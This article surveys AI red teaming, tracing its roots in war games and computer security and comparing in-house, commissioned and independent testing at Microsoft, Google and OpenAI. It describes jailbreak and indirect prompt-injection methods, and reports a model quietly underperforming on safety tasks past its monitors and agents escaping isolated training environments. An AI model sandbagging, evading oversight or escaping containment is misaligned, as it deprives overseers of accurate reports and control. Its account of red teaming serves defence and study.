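# Red teaming of AI systems by outside ethical hackers

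## What AI red teaming is and what it took from computer security

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws before someone else exploits them. Red teamers think like attackers and use their methods, then report what they find to whoever can fix it. In AI, the target is usually a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text that answers questions and, increasingly, carries out tasks) or a product built around one. The attack may be as simple as a cleverly worded request. The attackers may be employees of the company that built the model, outsiders whom the company hires or invites, or ordinary users who suspect a flaw.

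AI companies took red teaming, and most of its vocabulary, from computer security, where outside "white-hat" or ethical hackers have tested other people's products since the 1990s. An ethical hacker looks for flaws so that they can be fixed, and follows rules meant to avoid harm. A flaw is any condition or behaviour that lets a system violate a safety, security or similar policy, whether or not harm has occurred. However, *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming still lacks formal procedures and an established practice of responsible disclosure, both of which security professionals developed over decades.

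### From war games to computer networks

The use of red and blue for opposing sides is older than computers. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game by Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours from there to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that ran simulations for the US government during the Cold War. In these, a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. The term "red team" dates from the 1960s and did not always refer to a mock battle. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, once set up a red team and a blue team to explore which contractor should get an experimental aircraft contract.

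Red teaming has long had a second sense, in which the red team challenges its own side's assumptions. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA created a unit called Red Cell to do this, and the US Army began training officers at Fort Leavenworth to question assumptions in their own planning. Majumdar and colleagues think AI companies have lost this part of the tradition. They argue that a red team should start work before anyone builds anything, by asking whether AI is the right solution to the problem, because testing a finished model comes too late for that. They are right about the history, but most people today use "AI red teaming" to mean mock attacks on an existing model. The security specialists from whom they took the term also used it to mean mock attacks on existing systems.

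The National Security Agency (NSA) pioneered red teaming in computer security, setting up red teams in the 1980s to probe the security of classified systems. In the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for much the same job. In June 1997 the NSA played the red team in Eligible Receiver, an unannounced Defense Department exercise that included mock cyberattacks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary reproduces the US government's current definition of a red team: "a group of people authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack". The purpose is to improve an organisation's defences by showing what a successful attack would do and what works against it. AI researchers later dropped the word "authorized".

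### How security people divide the work

Penetration tests and red team exercises are both invited attacks, but a penetration test is narrower. Evaluators with permission imitate real attacks on a particular application or network to look for ways around its security features. The people who defend it generally know about the test. A red team is given a goal, such as reaching a certain server, and may take any route its rules of engagement allow, which can include misleading an employee by phone or walking through an unlocked door. These rules are a written agreement on which systems are off limits, which methods the team may use and how much damage it may do. The defenders get no warning and treat the intrusion as real.

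A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. Hackers don't need an invitation to take part, and those who find nothing earn nothing. A vulnerability disclosure policy, which may or may not offer payment, is an organisation's published rules for testing its systems and reporting flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes such a policy as rules of engagement for third-party hackers. Outsiders can read it to learn what the owner will tolerate.

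In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately and the owner gets an agreed time to repair it before it is made public. The recipient first triages the report, checking whether it is valid, how serious it is and who must act. Triage determines whether a programme open to strangers succeeds or is overwhelmed by reports, as the next example shows.

### One flaw, from report to published fix

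curl is a free program, with an accompanying library, for transferring data over the internet. Most people have never heard of it and use it daily, because other software has it built in; its founder, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at over twenty billion. On July 17, 2023 a hacker with the username selmelc sent the project a report through HackerOne, a company that runs a platform for such reports.

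When a web server answers a request, it sends descriptive lines called headers before the content. curl stored these headers in memory without limiting their number or size, so a malicious server could keep sending them until curl ran out of memory. curl's *HTTP headers eat all memory* (2023) lists a published fix on September 13, 58 days after that July report.

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the curl security team handled reports when it still paid for them. Each report stayed private between the reporter and the team, which had seven experienced maintainers by 2025. One of them replied within an hour on average. The team received three or four reports a week, and most did not identify a security problem. Some of these described ordinary bugs, which the team moved to its public list. For the small fraction that described real vulnerabilities, the reporter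 and the team worked out what triggered the flaw, what an attacker could do with it, and whether its severity was low, medium, high or critical.

The team rated the header flaw medium, and Stenberg wrote the fix, which makes curl return an error if the headers of a single response exceed 300 kilobytes. The team usually posted fixes for low and medium flaws publicly without mentioning security, so that the new code got some testing before anyone had reason to study it for an attack. It held back fixes for high and critical flaws until about 48 hours before release.

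The flaw is listed as CVE-2023-38039 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability its own number. With the number, an administrator in one country and a software vendor in another can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The CVE project lets some organisations, including curl, issue numbers for their own products. A companion list, the Common Weakness Enumeration, sorts flaws by kind, and the header flaw belongs to type 770, allocation of resources without limits.

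On September 6 the curl team privately told the maintainers of open-source operating systems about the flaw so that they could prepare updates. A week later it released the repaired version 8.3.0, along with an advisory that named the affected versions, the change that had introduced the mistake and the hacker who had reported it. Two other releases had gone out in July, days after the report, without a fix because the team had not finished one in time. For eight weeks, users unknowingly ran software with a flaw that the curl team knew about. Coordinated disclosure leaves users uninformed while a fix is prepared, but it also makes attackers less likely to know about the flaw.

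Developers fix serious flaws faster. On September 30, 2023, Jay Satiro reported that an overlong host name could make curl write past the end of a block of memory, which in the worst case lets an attacker tamper with the program. curl's *SOCKS5 heap buffer overflow* (2023) dates the fix to October 11, eleven days later, and credits Satiro with both the report and the patch. Stenberg, who had written the faulty code, admits in *How I made a heap overflow in curl* (2023) that the flaw went undetected for 1,315 days, even though the team repeatedly ran automatic code checkers on the project. Satiro received $4,660, the largest bounty for a curl flaw until then, from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that pays for reports of flaws in widely used open-source software.

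The curl team ended that bounty in January 2026 because people had begun to send in large numbers of worthless reports written with AI. Stenberg told The Stack, a technology news site, that the bounty had turned up about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000, which is a low price for flaws in such widely used software. The team also left HackerOne, but decided within weeks that leaving had been a mistake. *curl security moves again* (2026) announced that the team would return on March 1, still without paying for reports.

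curl's disclosure policy now asks reporters to explain themselves briefly in their own "human voice". The team handles only high and critical flaws in private, so a reporter who found the header problem today would probably take it straight to the public list. The policy also includes a long catalogue of things that do not count as vulnerabilities: small memory leaks, transfers that never end, most crashes that a malicious server can cause, and any attack that begins by tricking a user into typing a bad command. It took the maintainers hundreds of reports to learn where those lines should run.

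### How hackers and vendors came to terms

*Hacking Security*, by Goerzen and Coleman, describes how software companies in the mid-1990s often dismissed the flaws hackers reported to them as "theoretical" and told customers that the hackers were the real danger. A hacker group called the L0pht responded with a motto about making the theoretical practical. Some hackers published everything they found on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, a practice known as full disclosure. This gave criminals and system administrators the same information, and its defenders hoped that embarrassment would force companies to fix the flaws quickly. Another group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, released Back Orifice, a tool that let even amateurs take over a Windows computer remotely. Microsoft denied responsibility and blamed the hackers.

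Attitudes toward hackers changed around the turn of the century. Members of the L0pht had begun to meet executives and politicians and to present themselves as people who broke into things to secure them. The labels "black hat", "white hat" and "gray hat" come from this period. Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats* treats them as part of a campaign for respectability, a way for hackers to signal how far they would work inside the law. The dotcom boom gave companies more to lose, and US officials had started to worry about a "cyber Pearl Harbor". By the early 2000s, companies including Microsoft were competing to hire hackers, and the L0pht had merged into a security firm.

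Hackers and vendors then wrote the first coordinated disclosure policies together, under which a hacker kept a flaw secret until the vendor fixed it or failed to take it seriously. This put pressure on vendors, since the details might come out if they ignored a report. Goerzen and Coleman think that many hackers became less combative once companies hired them, and they credit the earlier hostility with most of the security that consumers have now. It is hard to say how much the hostility contributed, because the boom and the government's fears pushed in the same direction at the same time. Despite the new policies, companies went on threatening and suing academics who studied their products, as Longpre and colleagues note, and the US Justice Department did not issue guidance against charging good-faith security researchers until 2022.

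### How the term changed in AI

Two things happened in 2018. In February a group of 26 researchers, from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere, published a report on how criminals and governments might abuse AI. In it Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, urged AI researchers to learn from computer security, and put red teaming and the responsible disclosure of AI vulnerabilities on their list of practices to explore. The same year Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed Microsoft's AI Red Team. Siva Kumar recruited cybersecurity experts and had them probe AI products for weaknesses, much as the company did with all its other software. (In 2020 a group of researchers went further and proposed a community of red teamers that would work across companies.)

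Meanwhile another group at Microsoft, under Forough Poursabzi, was studying whether AI that generates text and images could do harm without anyone breaking into a system. In *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, an article for Microsoft's news site, Ray (2024) describes how the two groups merged. The combined team added a linguist, a neuroscientist and a national security specialist, and its members speak 17 languages. Its work had by then become different from conventional security, where a neuroscientist would be of little use.

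OpenAI first brought in outside red teamers in 2022, for its image generator DALL-E 2. In August 2023, the White House co-hosted the first large public red-teaming event, at the hacker conference DEF CON in Las Vegas. Thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models. For example, they tried to make a model confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem, or reveal a made-up credit card number that it was supposed to protect.

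CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, questioned whether this was hacking. The visitors mostly typed prompts, looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce what its safeguards are meant to block. A person can find a jailbreak without access to the computers that run the model. CSET reported that some experts think this resembles stress testing more than a security red team's work, and warned that two companies can both say they have "red-teamed" a model and mean very different things.

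President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 defined AI red teaming as organised testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. The weaknesses included harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and the potential for misuse. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but its wording is still in use, and Majumdar and colleagues give a working definition that is nearly the same. Longpre and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to mean the testing of released systems by third-party ethical hackers, with or without the developer's explicit consent.

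| Definition | Who attacks | The owner's part | What they attack | What they look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | A group organised for the purpose | Must authorise it | An organisation's defences | What a real attacker could achieve |
| 2023 executive order | Mostly dedicated red teams | Often collaborates | An AI system, often in a controlled setting | Flaws of any kind, including harmful outputs |
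| Longpre and colleagues | Third-party ethical hackers | Consent optional | AI systems already in public use | Behaviour the company's usage policy disallows |

Much of the argument over who should red-team AI stems from the differences in the third column. By the security definition, a stranger who tests a chatbot uninvited is not a red team. Security people would call that person a vulnerability researcher and point to a disclosure policy or a bug bounty as the proper channel. Longpre and colleagues' call for independent red teaming asks for something that software companies have mostly learned to accept, but it uses a term that implied permission in software. Someone who has the executive order's definition in mind may think the request is far more radical.

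### Security flaws and harmful outputs

The other big change is in what testers look for. In security testing, they check whether an attacker can do something the system's owner never allowed, such as copying the model, reading private data through a connected service, or corrupting the training data so that a trigger word sets off hidden behaviour. In testing for harmful outputs, they check whether the system, working more or less as built, will give someone hate speech, false medical advice or help with a weapon. CSET puts the first under AI security and the second under AI safety, and complains that prompt-based red teaming has favoured safety to the detriment of security.

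Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, made a similar distinction about social media in a 2019 speech that Goerzen and Coleman recount. He showed a triangle with a small tip labelled "InfoSec" and a large base labelled "Abuse", by which he meant "the technically correct use of the products we build, to cause harm". Stamos said that most people who suffer because of technology suffer from this kind of abuse, but that security specialists had spent their careers on InfoSec.

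The two kinds of test protect different people. Sinha and colleagues point out that traditional security red teams worry mainly about harm to the organisation that owns the system, such as lost money or a damaged reputation, whereas a harmful answer from an AI system may hurt the user or someone who has never used the product. The tests also need different evidence. The hacker who reported the header flaw could show memory filling up, and the maintainers could set a limit of 300 kilobytes. No such limit exists for how insulting a joke may be, so a team judging one needs people who know the language and culture it is told in.

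Harmful-output problems and security problems overlap in practice. Someone can steal a user's files using only words, by hiding instructions in a web page that cause an AI assistant reading the page to send the files to a stranger. A jailbreak that yields a racist poem is a harmful-output problem, but one that yields working code for a break-in looks much more like a security problem.

### Three degrees of independence

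In in-house, or first-party, testing, the developer's own staff test the system. They can start long before release, see parts of the system that customers cannot, and talk directly to the engineers who can change it. Microsoft has built its programme around an in-house team that is separate from the people who build its products.

In commissioned, or second-party, testing, the developer selects, invites or pays outsiders to test its system. This lets a company consult a virologist for a month, for example, without hiring one, while controlling who sees an unreleased model. OpenAI is the best-known advocate of this approach, and Longpre and colleagues use it as their example of testing by invitation before release.

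Independent, or third-party, testing is testing by outsiders whom the developer neither selected nor controls. It generally begins once the public can use the system. Longpre and colleagues, most of them academics who had tested AI systems themselves, favour it, arguing that a company that picks its own testers has a conflict of interest.

"Outside tester" covers both the second and third groups. The line between them is not always clear. In an open bug bounty, the developer pays and sets the rules, but anyone can take part. At DEF CON, companies supplied the models and the public attacked them. In such cases, it is more useful to ask who chose the testers, who paid them and who could stop them from publishing than to ask which group they belong to.

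## The case for in-house red teams

Defenders of in-house red teams argue that employees can do things outsiders mostly cannot, because they start early, have inside knowledge and deal directly with the engineers. They do not defend these teams as independent, since the developer chooses the testers, pays them and decides what they may publish.

Timing is probably the strongest part of this argument. curl's users ran flawed software for eight weeks after the header report because the program was already on their machines. If staff find a flaw and the company fixes it before launch, users are never exposed to it. Early access also gives testers time to learn. Microsoft's AI Red Team tried GPT-4 before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Its founder, Siva Kumar, recalls in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team* that the team's tools, list of known failures and procedures all stopped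 working on the new model, and that the team more or less had to start again.

Employees also know the system. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) mostly recommend more outside scrutiny of AI companies, including third-party audits and bounties, but they grant that AI systems differ so much in their properties and risks that in-house expertise is valuable, at least for organisations that can afford it. Drawing on Google's experience, Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) say in *How Google Does It* that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a company has built the model into a product and let it act or read sensitive information. A tester then needs to know which files the model can open and which actions it can take. An employee can look that up instead of having to work it out from the model's replies, as an outsider would.

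In-house testing also helps keep sensitive material secret. Before a model's release, Microsoft's team checks whether it will produce a recipe for turning botulinum toxin into an aerosol. If it does, as few people as possible should read the output. Developers also want to keep their unreleased models and training methods from competitors. Secrecy is a weaker argument than the other two, since an outsider can sign a confidentiality agreement, but each extra person who sees such material adds some risk.

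### How Microsoft's team works

The team now includes experts on bioweapons and social psychology, military veterans and people who have been in prison. Siva Kumar says that 95% of its members speak more than one language. The team's paper, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), covers more than 80 operations on over 100 products since 2021. Apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants) 15%, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. So about three-quarters of the products were built around a model, and knowledge of the surrounding system helps most with these.

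The team describes every operation in the same terms. Each begins with a system to test and an actor for the testers to imitate, who may be a criminal or an ordinary user who means no harm. The testers choose their techniques, look for the weakness that makes a failure possible, and record its impact, such as what an attacker could gain or how a user could suffer.

In one operation, the testers examined an application that used AI to process videos and found that it relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a free program for handling video files. An attacker could upload a specially made video that caused the service to send requests to computers inside its own network, and might reach internal resources that way. Any security tester of the past twenty years would have recognised this problem, and the remedy was to update FFmpeg and cut off its access to the network.

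In another operation, the testers played users in distress instead of attackers to see how a chatbot would respond. Siva Kumar explains that people turn to copilots after losing a pet, for example, and that a badly tested system could make their distress worse or give them bad medical advice. This kind of weakness is much harder to identify precisely than an outdated program, and it is also much harder to say when it has been fixed.

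The red team says that it only identifies risks and that product teams have the resources to fix them. According to Ray, it passes each issue to a separate group, the Responsible AI Measurement Team, which evaluates how serious the threat is, and other groups then deal with it. For Microsoft's Phi-3 language models, testers and developers went through several rounds of attack and repair, which the team calls a "break-fix" cycle. Such a cycle is much easier to arrange when everyone works for the same company.

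One of the team's eight lessons, that attackers rarely need sophisticated methods, complicates the case for in-house testing. Academic researchers had shown that a computer can calculate strings of odd characters that, when added to a request, get it past a model's safety filters. But when Siva Kumar's team searched Reddit, Discord, 4Chan and other forums where people trade jailbreaks, it found none of these strings. People were sharing prompts written in ordinary language, such as "Do Anything Now". If those attacks matter most, a tester doesn't need to see inside the model to find them, and an employee's special access is less of an advantage than it first appears.

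### How Google's team differs

Google's AI Red Team, which it presented in July 2023, has stayed closer to the security tradition. The team starts an exercise by describing an attacker, such as a government, a criminal group or a malicious employee, and what that attacker can do and wants to achieve. It then plans the steps the attacker would take, using reports from Google's threat intelligence staff about real attacks. A separate group in the Trust and Safety department tests for abusive content and shares its insights, whereas Microsoft put both kinds of testing into one team.

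Some attacks on AI first require access to an internal computer. For these, Google's conventional red team may break in and hand over to the AI specialists, who attack the model from there. Few companies would let outsiders try this on their working systems. Even Google's own staff follow strict rules of engagement. They may attack only systems that Google's parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages, and they may not bribe, coerce or threaten anyone. They are also forbidden to touch real customer data, so they create artificial accounts to attack.

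Google's red teamers keep a detailed log, which the company's defenders use to tell the exercise from a real attack. Afterwards the two sides compare notes on what the defenders detected and missed. An outsider who reports a jailbreak usually cannot learn whether it set off an alarm. In-house red teaming can therefore test a company's defenders, the original purpose of a security red team, as well as its products.

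### How far in-house teams have automated the work

Microsoft's team says it had to automate testing because the company was making more AI products than people could test by hand. Its tool, PyRIT, sends a model large numbers of prompts, rewrites them in different forms and scores the replies. It can also repeat a prompt many times, because a model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. Microsoft has released PyRIT for anyone to use.

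Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has automated more of the process. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that continuously attacks past, current and future versions of the company's Gemini models. It uses indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI assistant will read. One program writes such an instruction, tries it on many invented conversations containing invented secrets, and revises it to succeed more often. A second program counts an attack as successful only if the model issues the command that would send the secret out. DeepMind then trains later models on examples of the attacks. Only the developer can test and train future versions this way, because nobody else has them.

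In July 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Red, a model trained to attack its other models. GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again, much as a human tester would. Training it took as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs of post-training, the stage that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from large amounts of text. In a test on an AI agent that ran a vending machine, GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order. InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes this test and cites OpenAI's figures that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of attack scenarios and human testers in 13%.

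OpenAI uses GPT-Red to train its products, and credits it with making GPT-5.6 Sol fail six times less often on the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection, in which the user types the malicious instruction. This is good evidence that a developer can quickly turn attacks into better defences, but weaker evidence that those defences will stop attacks unlike GPT-Red's. Shi and colleagues warn that this kind of training improves resistance to known attacks, and that no one can list all the possible ones.

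For the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI also spent over 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. These are inputs that work across nearly all the requests a model should refuse. The company said it would continue automated testing after launch, and would reproduce each reported jailbreak, work on a fix and retest.

*The Evolving Role of the Red Team* (Fabian, 2026) advises Google's red teams to build AI agents that imitate attackers' agents, starting with one part of an exercise, such as reconnaissance, and connecting the parts later. Fabian, who leads Google's red teams, thinks defenders start with an advantage because they know their own environment, but they have to use that knowledge before an attacker's agents can map that environment.

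Testers still see a role for people. Siva Kumar wrote in April 2025 that judging whether a model has a dangerous technical ability takes real experts, and that only a person can tell whether an answer makes people uncomfortable. Microsoft's report also lists knowledge of languages and cultures as a reason to use people. The need for technical experts may not last, given how much models have improved since then. The need for people to judge discomfort seems likely to last longer, because those tests measure a human reaction. Despite its automation, OpenAI still used human experts and outside testers on GPT-5.6.

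Automated testers can also underperform without the company noticing. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-6 Astra model had quietly underperformed on safety research tasks, including red teaming, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it. The security news site SecurityWeek reported the disclosure in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026). If an AI tester holds back, the company using it may conclude that its defences are stronger than they are. Outsiders who use the same model would face the same problem, but the risk is greater for a company that has replaced most of its human testers.

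### Shared assumptions and unpublished evidence

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the value of in-house expertise, but observe that developers often fail to anticipate the risks of their own systems, and that people who did not help build a system may find it easier to think like an attacker. Microsoft partly addresses this by keeping its red team separate from its product teams. The red team's members still work for the same company, though, and hear the same account of what a product is for and who will use it. Hiring people with unusual backgrounds helps, but they too have a stake in the launch once they are employees.

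Deadlines are another difficulty. Daniels and Muneer (2026), in *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications*, write that the pace of AI has put businesses under "immense pressure" to prioritize new features and early release over security. Both test other companies' applications for Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. An in-house team feels this pressure directly, because the colleagues waiting for its results have a launch date to meet.

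Outsiders can rarely check what in-house teams report. Microsoft's account of 100 products counts operations and types of product, but not how many flaws the team found, how many were serious, or how many Microsoft fixed before release. Its five case studies don't name the products. Readers learn a good deal about how the team works but almost nothing about whether a particular Copilot is safe. OpenAI's claims about GPT-Red are even harder to check. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI decided not to release the tool because it works too well. That is a sensible reason to withhold a hacking tool, but it means that nobody else can test whether GPT-Red still succeeds in 84% of scenarios or try it on a competitor's model.

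### Can in-house testers delay a launch?

Defenders of in-house teams have a good reply to much of this, which is that influence over a model's release matters more than independence. An outsider who publishes a flaw in a released model can embarrass the company, but by then millions of people may be using the model. A tester who can delay the launch until the flaw is fixed protects all of them, even if the public never hears of it. This argument holds only if in-house testers have that influence, and the published evidence that they do is limited.

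Siva Kumar says that Microsoft's red team has tested every flagship Copilot and every release of the Phi models. The team usually tests products before customers get them, but that doesn't mean it can stop a release. It neither measures how serious its findings are nor fixes them, so someone else presumably decides whether to go ahead. Google's team writes up its attacks and shares them with the groups concerned, which use them to improve security and decide where to invest. These reports are also advice, and Google admitted in 2023 that some attacks may have no simple fix. In such cases a company must choose between delaying the product, limiting what it can do and accepting the risk, and neither company has described giving its red team the final say.

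The closest thing to an example comes from OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026. It describes resuming frontier model training with stronger defences after a pause, and reports that in-house AI agents had found ways out of the isolated environments meant to contain such models. This suggests that in-house findings can affect a company's most important work, though the case concerned training, and management may have ordered the pause for other reasons.

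In-house testers may have more influence through training than through any formal power over releases. When DeepMind trains Gemini on the attacks that its own system has discovered, the model improves without anyone having to persuade the company to change the launch date. Outsiders have no comparable way to change the product. Training does not help, however, when it cannot remove a flaw or when the company should not release the model at all.

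Microsoft itself doesn't claim that internal testing is enough. Its December policy paper, *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), calls for rigorous internal evaluation together with assessment by qualified third parties, and for a law requiring government testing of the most advanced models before companies release them. The company has also begun to look outside for red teamers through its External Red Team Alliance, a partnership with universities, researchers and regional experts (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*).

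## The case for outside testers chosen by the developer

Commissioned testing is a compromise between testing by staff and testing by strangers. Its supporters argue that outsiders bring knowledge, languages and fresh perspectives that no company can keep on its payroll, while the developer still controls who handles a dangerous model. Microsoft has a varied in-house team but now accepts that it needs such help. Siva Kumar writes that many of the riskiest failures require expertise or regional understanding "that no single internal team can fully replicate on its own".

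*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) is OpenAI's fullest account of how it uses outside testers, and it includes examples of what they contributed. Testers of DALL-E got around the block on sexually explicit images with "visual synonyms", which describe something that looks like the forbidden subject, and OpenAI strengthened its defences before release. Scientists judged how well the o1 models could plan biological experiments, which few software engineers could have done. Ahmad and colleagues also count independence as a benefit because outside opinions reduce conflicts of interest, but this is their least convincing reason, since OpenAI picks the outsiders.

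### How OpenAI runs a campaign

OpenAI uses the word "campaign" for each effort to test a particular model, system or area of concern. A campaign begins with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, how, and to whom. OpenAI's staff usually choose the first areas to test, because they have seen the early results and expect the model to have improved in certain areas. They attach questions to each area. In cybersecurity, for example, they ask whether the model makes it faster or cheaper to find and exploit flaws, or lets less skilled people do it. Outside testers can later add areas or make the questions more specific.

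OpenAI recruits testers according to the questions it wants answered. For GPT-4 it prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility of the model acting on its own or seeking power. For DALL-E 3 it was more interested in people's experience with misleading images and biased portrayals. The campaign for o1 covered jailbreaks, the planning of real-world attacks, the natural sciences and AI research itself, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). The company also considers testers' location, languages, age, gender and education.

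OpenAI then decides which version of the model the testers will attack. Ahmad and colleagues compare four possibilities:

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased, without safeguards | What the model can do before anyone restrains it | Harder to use, and unlike the final product |
| Unreleased, with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses what it should | Still less protected than the final product |
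| Unreleased, with safeguards on the model and the surrounding system | Whether some of the system's defences work | May lack the monitoring and enforcement that users will face |
| Released product | How all the defences work together | Users already have it |

Early testing leaves more time for repairs, but its findings may be out of date by launch. A tester might spend a week on a weakness that the next round of training would have removed anyway. OpenAI therefore sometimes gives testers several versions during one campaign.

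The testers also need access to the model. Some get an API, which lets their own programs send it requests. Others use the product that customers will use, or a special website that shows several of the model's answers side by side. The choice affects what they find, because a page that resembles ChatGPT encourages people to explore, whereas one designed for labelling data steers them towards set tasks.

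Testers receive written instructions that describe the model, its known limits and existing safeguards, and the areas OpenAI wants tested first. To discover new risks, OpenAI often keeps the instructions open-ended and lets people test as they like. A more structured campaign may specify the subject, the imagined attacker and the format for testers' findings.

Testers usually report in a fixed format. They record the prompt and the model's reply, or the whole conversation, and assign the problem to a category. They then rate the risk, for example as low, medium or high, and explain the rating. The explanation is especially useful when a chemist's findings go to staff who cannot tell whether a recipe would work.

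Once testers submit their reports, staff check whether OpenAI's policies cover each example and whether the model broke them. Sometimes no policy applies. During tests of GPT-4o's speech, for example, the model occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. This could help a fraudster, but it was also a bad way for an assistant to behave. OpenAI decided that the model should use only its preset voices, and built safeguards and tests to detect when it used another.

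The last step is to turn findings into tests that the company can repeat. When outsiders found gaps in DALL-E 3's defences against misleading, sexual and self-harm images, OpenAI took their prompts in some of these areas and had GPT-4 write many similar ones. DALL-E 3 receives its requests from a language model, which is supposed to refuse or rewrite the bad ones. A checking program based on GPT-4 tested whether the language model did so for each prompt in the enlarged set. OpenAI can easily rerun such a test on later versions, so a few people's work remains useful long after the campaign ends. A single jailbreak posted online by a stranger gives the company much less material for building tests.

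Some findings lead to further research. Testers noticed that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in formats such as Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. OpenAI then built tests of whether one model could disguise a message and another could read it.

### The limits OpenAI concedes

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge the method's weaknesses. A campaign examines a model at one point in time, but companies often change their models after release. It also takes a lot of staff time and money, which smaller developers may not have. This is partly why OpenAI puts so much effort into automated tests.

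The work can also harm testers psychologically, because they have to think like attackers and read disturbing material. This risk is a particular concern for testers from marginalised groups. The paper recommends mental health support, fair pay and informed consent.

Giving testers early access has two other drawbacks. Testers may discover a jailbreak that criminals don't yet know about, and it may leak. Many testers also have research or business interests, so seeing a model early gives them an advantage over competitors whom OpenAI didn't invite. Inviting more people would make that advantage less exclusive but leaks more likely.

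The most serious limit of this approach is that as models improve, fewer people know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous, and jailbreaking a model takes more effort. Outside expertise is the main reason to commission testers, so OpenAI will have to find increasingly specialised people to get the same benefit. Ahmad and colleagues hope that automated attacks will handle the routine work, freeing people for the areas where they are most useful.

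### Experts on call and firms under contract

OpenAI keeps a list of outsiders it can call on, so it doesn't have to recruit from scratch before every major launch. OpenAI (2023) invited experts in fields as varied as chemistry, law, child safety and linguistics to join this Red Teaming Network, and did not require experience with AI. It preferred people who spoke more than one language and had no conflicts of interest. Applications closed on December 1, 2023.

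Members earn money only for project work, which they do under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI decides who tests what, and some members may contribute as little as 5 to 10 hours a year. Nobody can search a large model thoroughly in that time, and automated attackers such as GPT-Red are better suited to searching. But a few hours may be enough for a virologist to recognise that an answer would really help someone grow a virus.

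OpenAI also asks experts to assess models without attacking them. Before it released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of experts tested its own biological scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, a version that answers any request, however harmful. The panel scored how much the answers would help novices and experts like themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes this from red teaming, which tries to break particular safeguards.

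OpenAI sometimes asks outsiders to check its methods. It retrained copies of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, to be as dangerous as possible so that it could see what a malicious user might achieve. Few organisations outside the major laboratories could have repeated this work, so outside reviewers spent several weeks examining the procedure and the results, and OpenAI changed the procedure in response. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in money or free use of its models, though some decline, and it says that no payment depends on the result.

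Security firms mostly test the developer's computer systems rather than the model's answers. In 2025 OpenAI brought in SpecterOps, which specialises in simulated attacks. Abdullahi reported in *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* that the work was continuous and covered OpenAI's corporate network, cloud services and live products. On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced a "security sprint" with another firm, Cathedral, whose researchers will work alongside OpenAI's staff and use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses. Later that week it brought in a third firm, Hacktron, to test the connections between its systems and other companies' services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026).

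Firms under contract generally get paid for their time even if they find nothing, so they can spend time examining parts of a system that are probably sound. Confirming that those parts are sound is useful to the company, but a bounty hunter would earn nothing for doing it.

### What bug bounties pay for

The rewards for ordinary security bugs have risen quickly. OpenAI raised its maximum from $20,000 in mid-2024 to $100,000 in 2025. In November 2026 it reached $172,000 including bonuses, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Few hackers will earn that much, because a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT has a base reward of up to $30,000, and only an exceptional one can earn $100,000 before bonuses.

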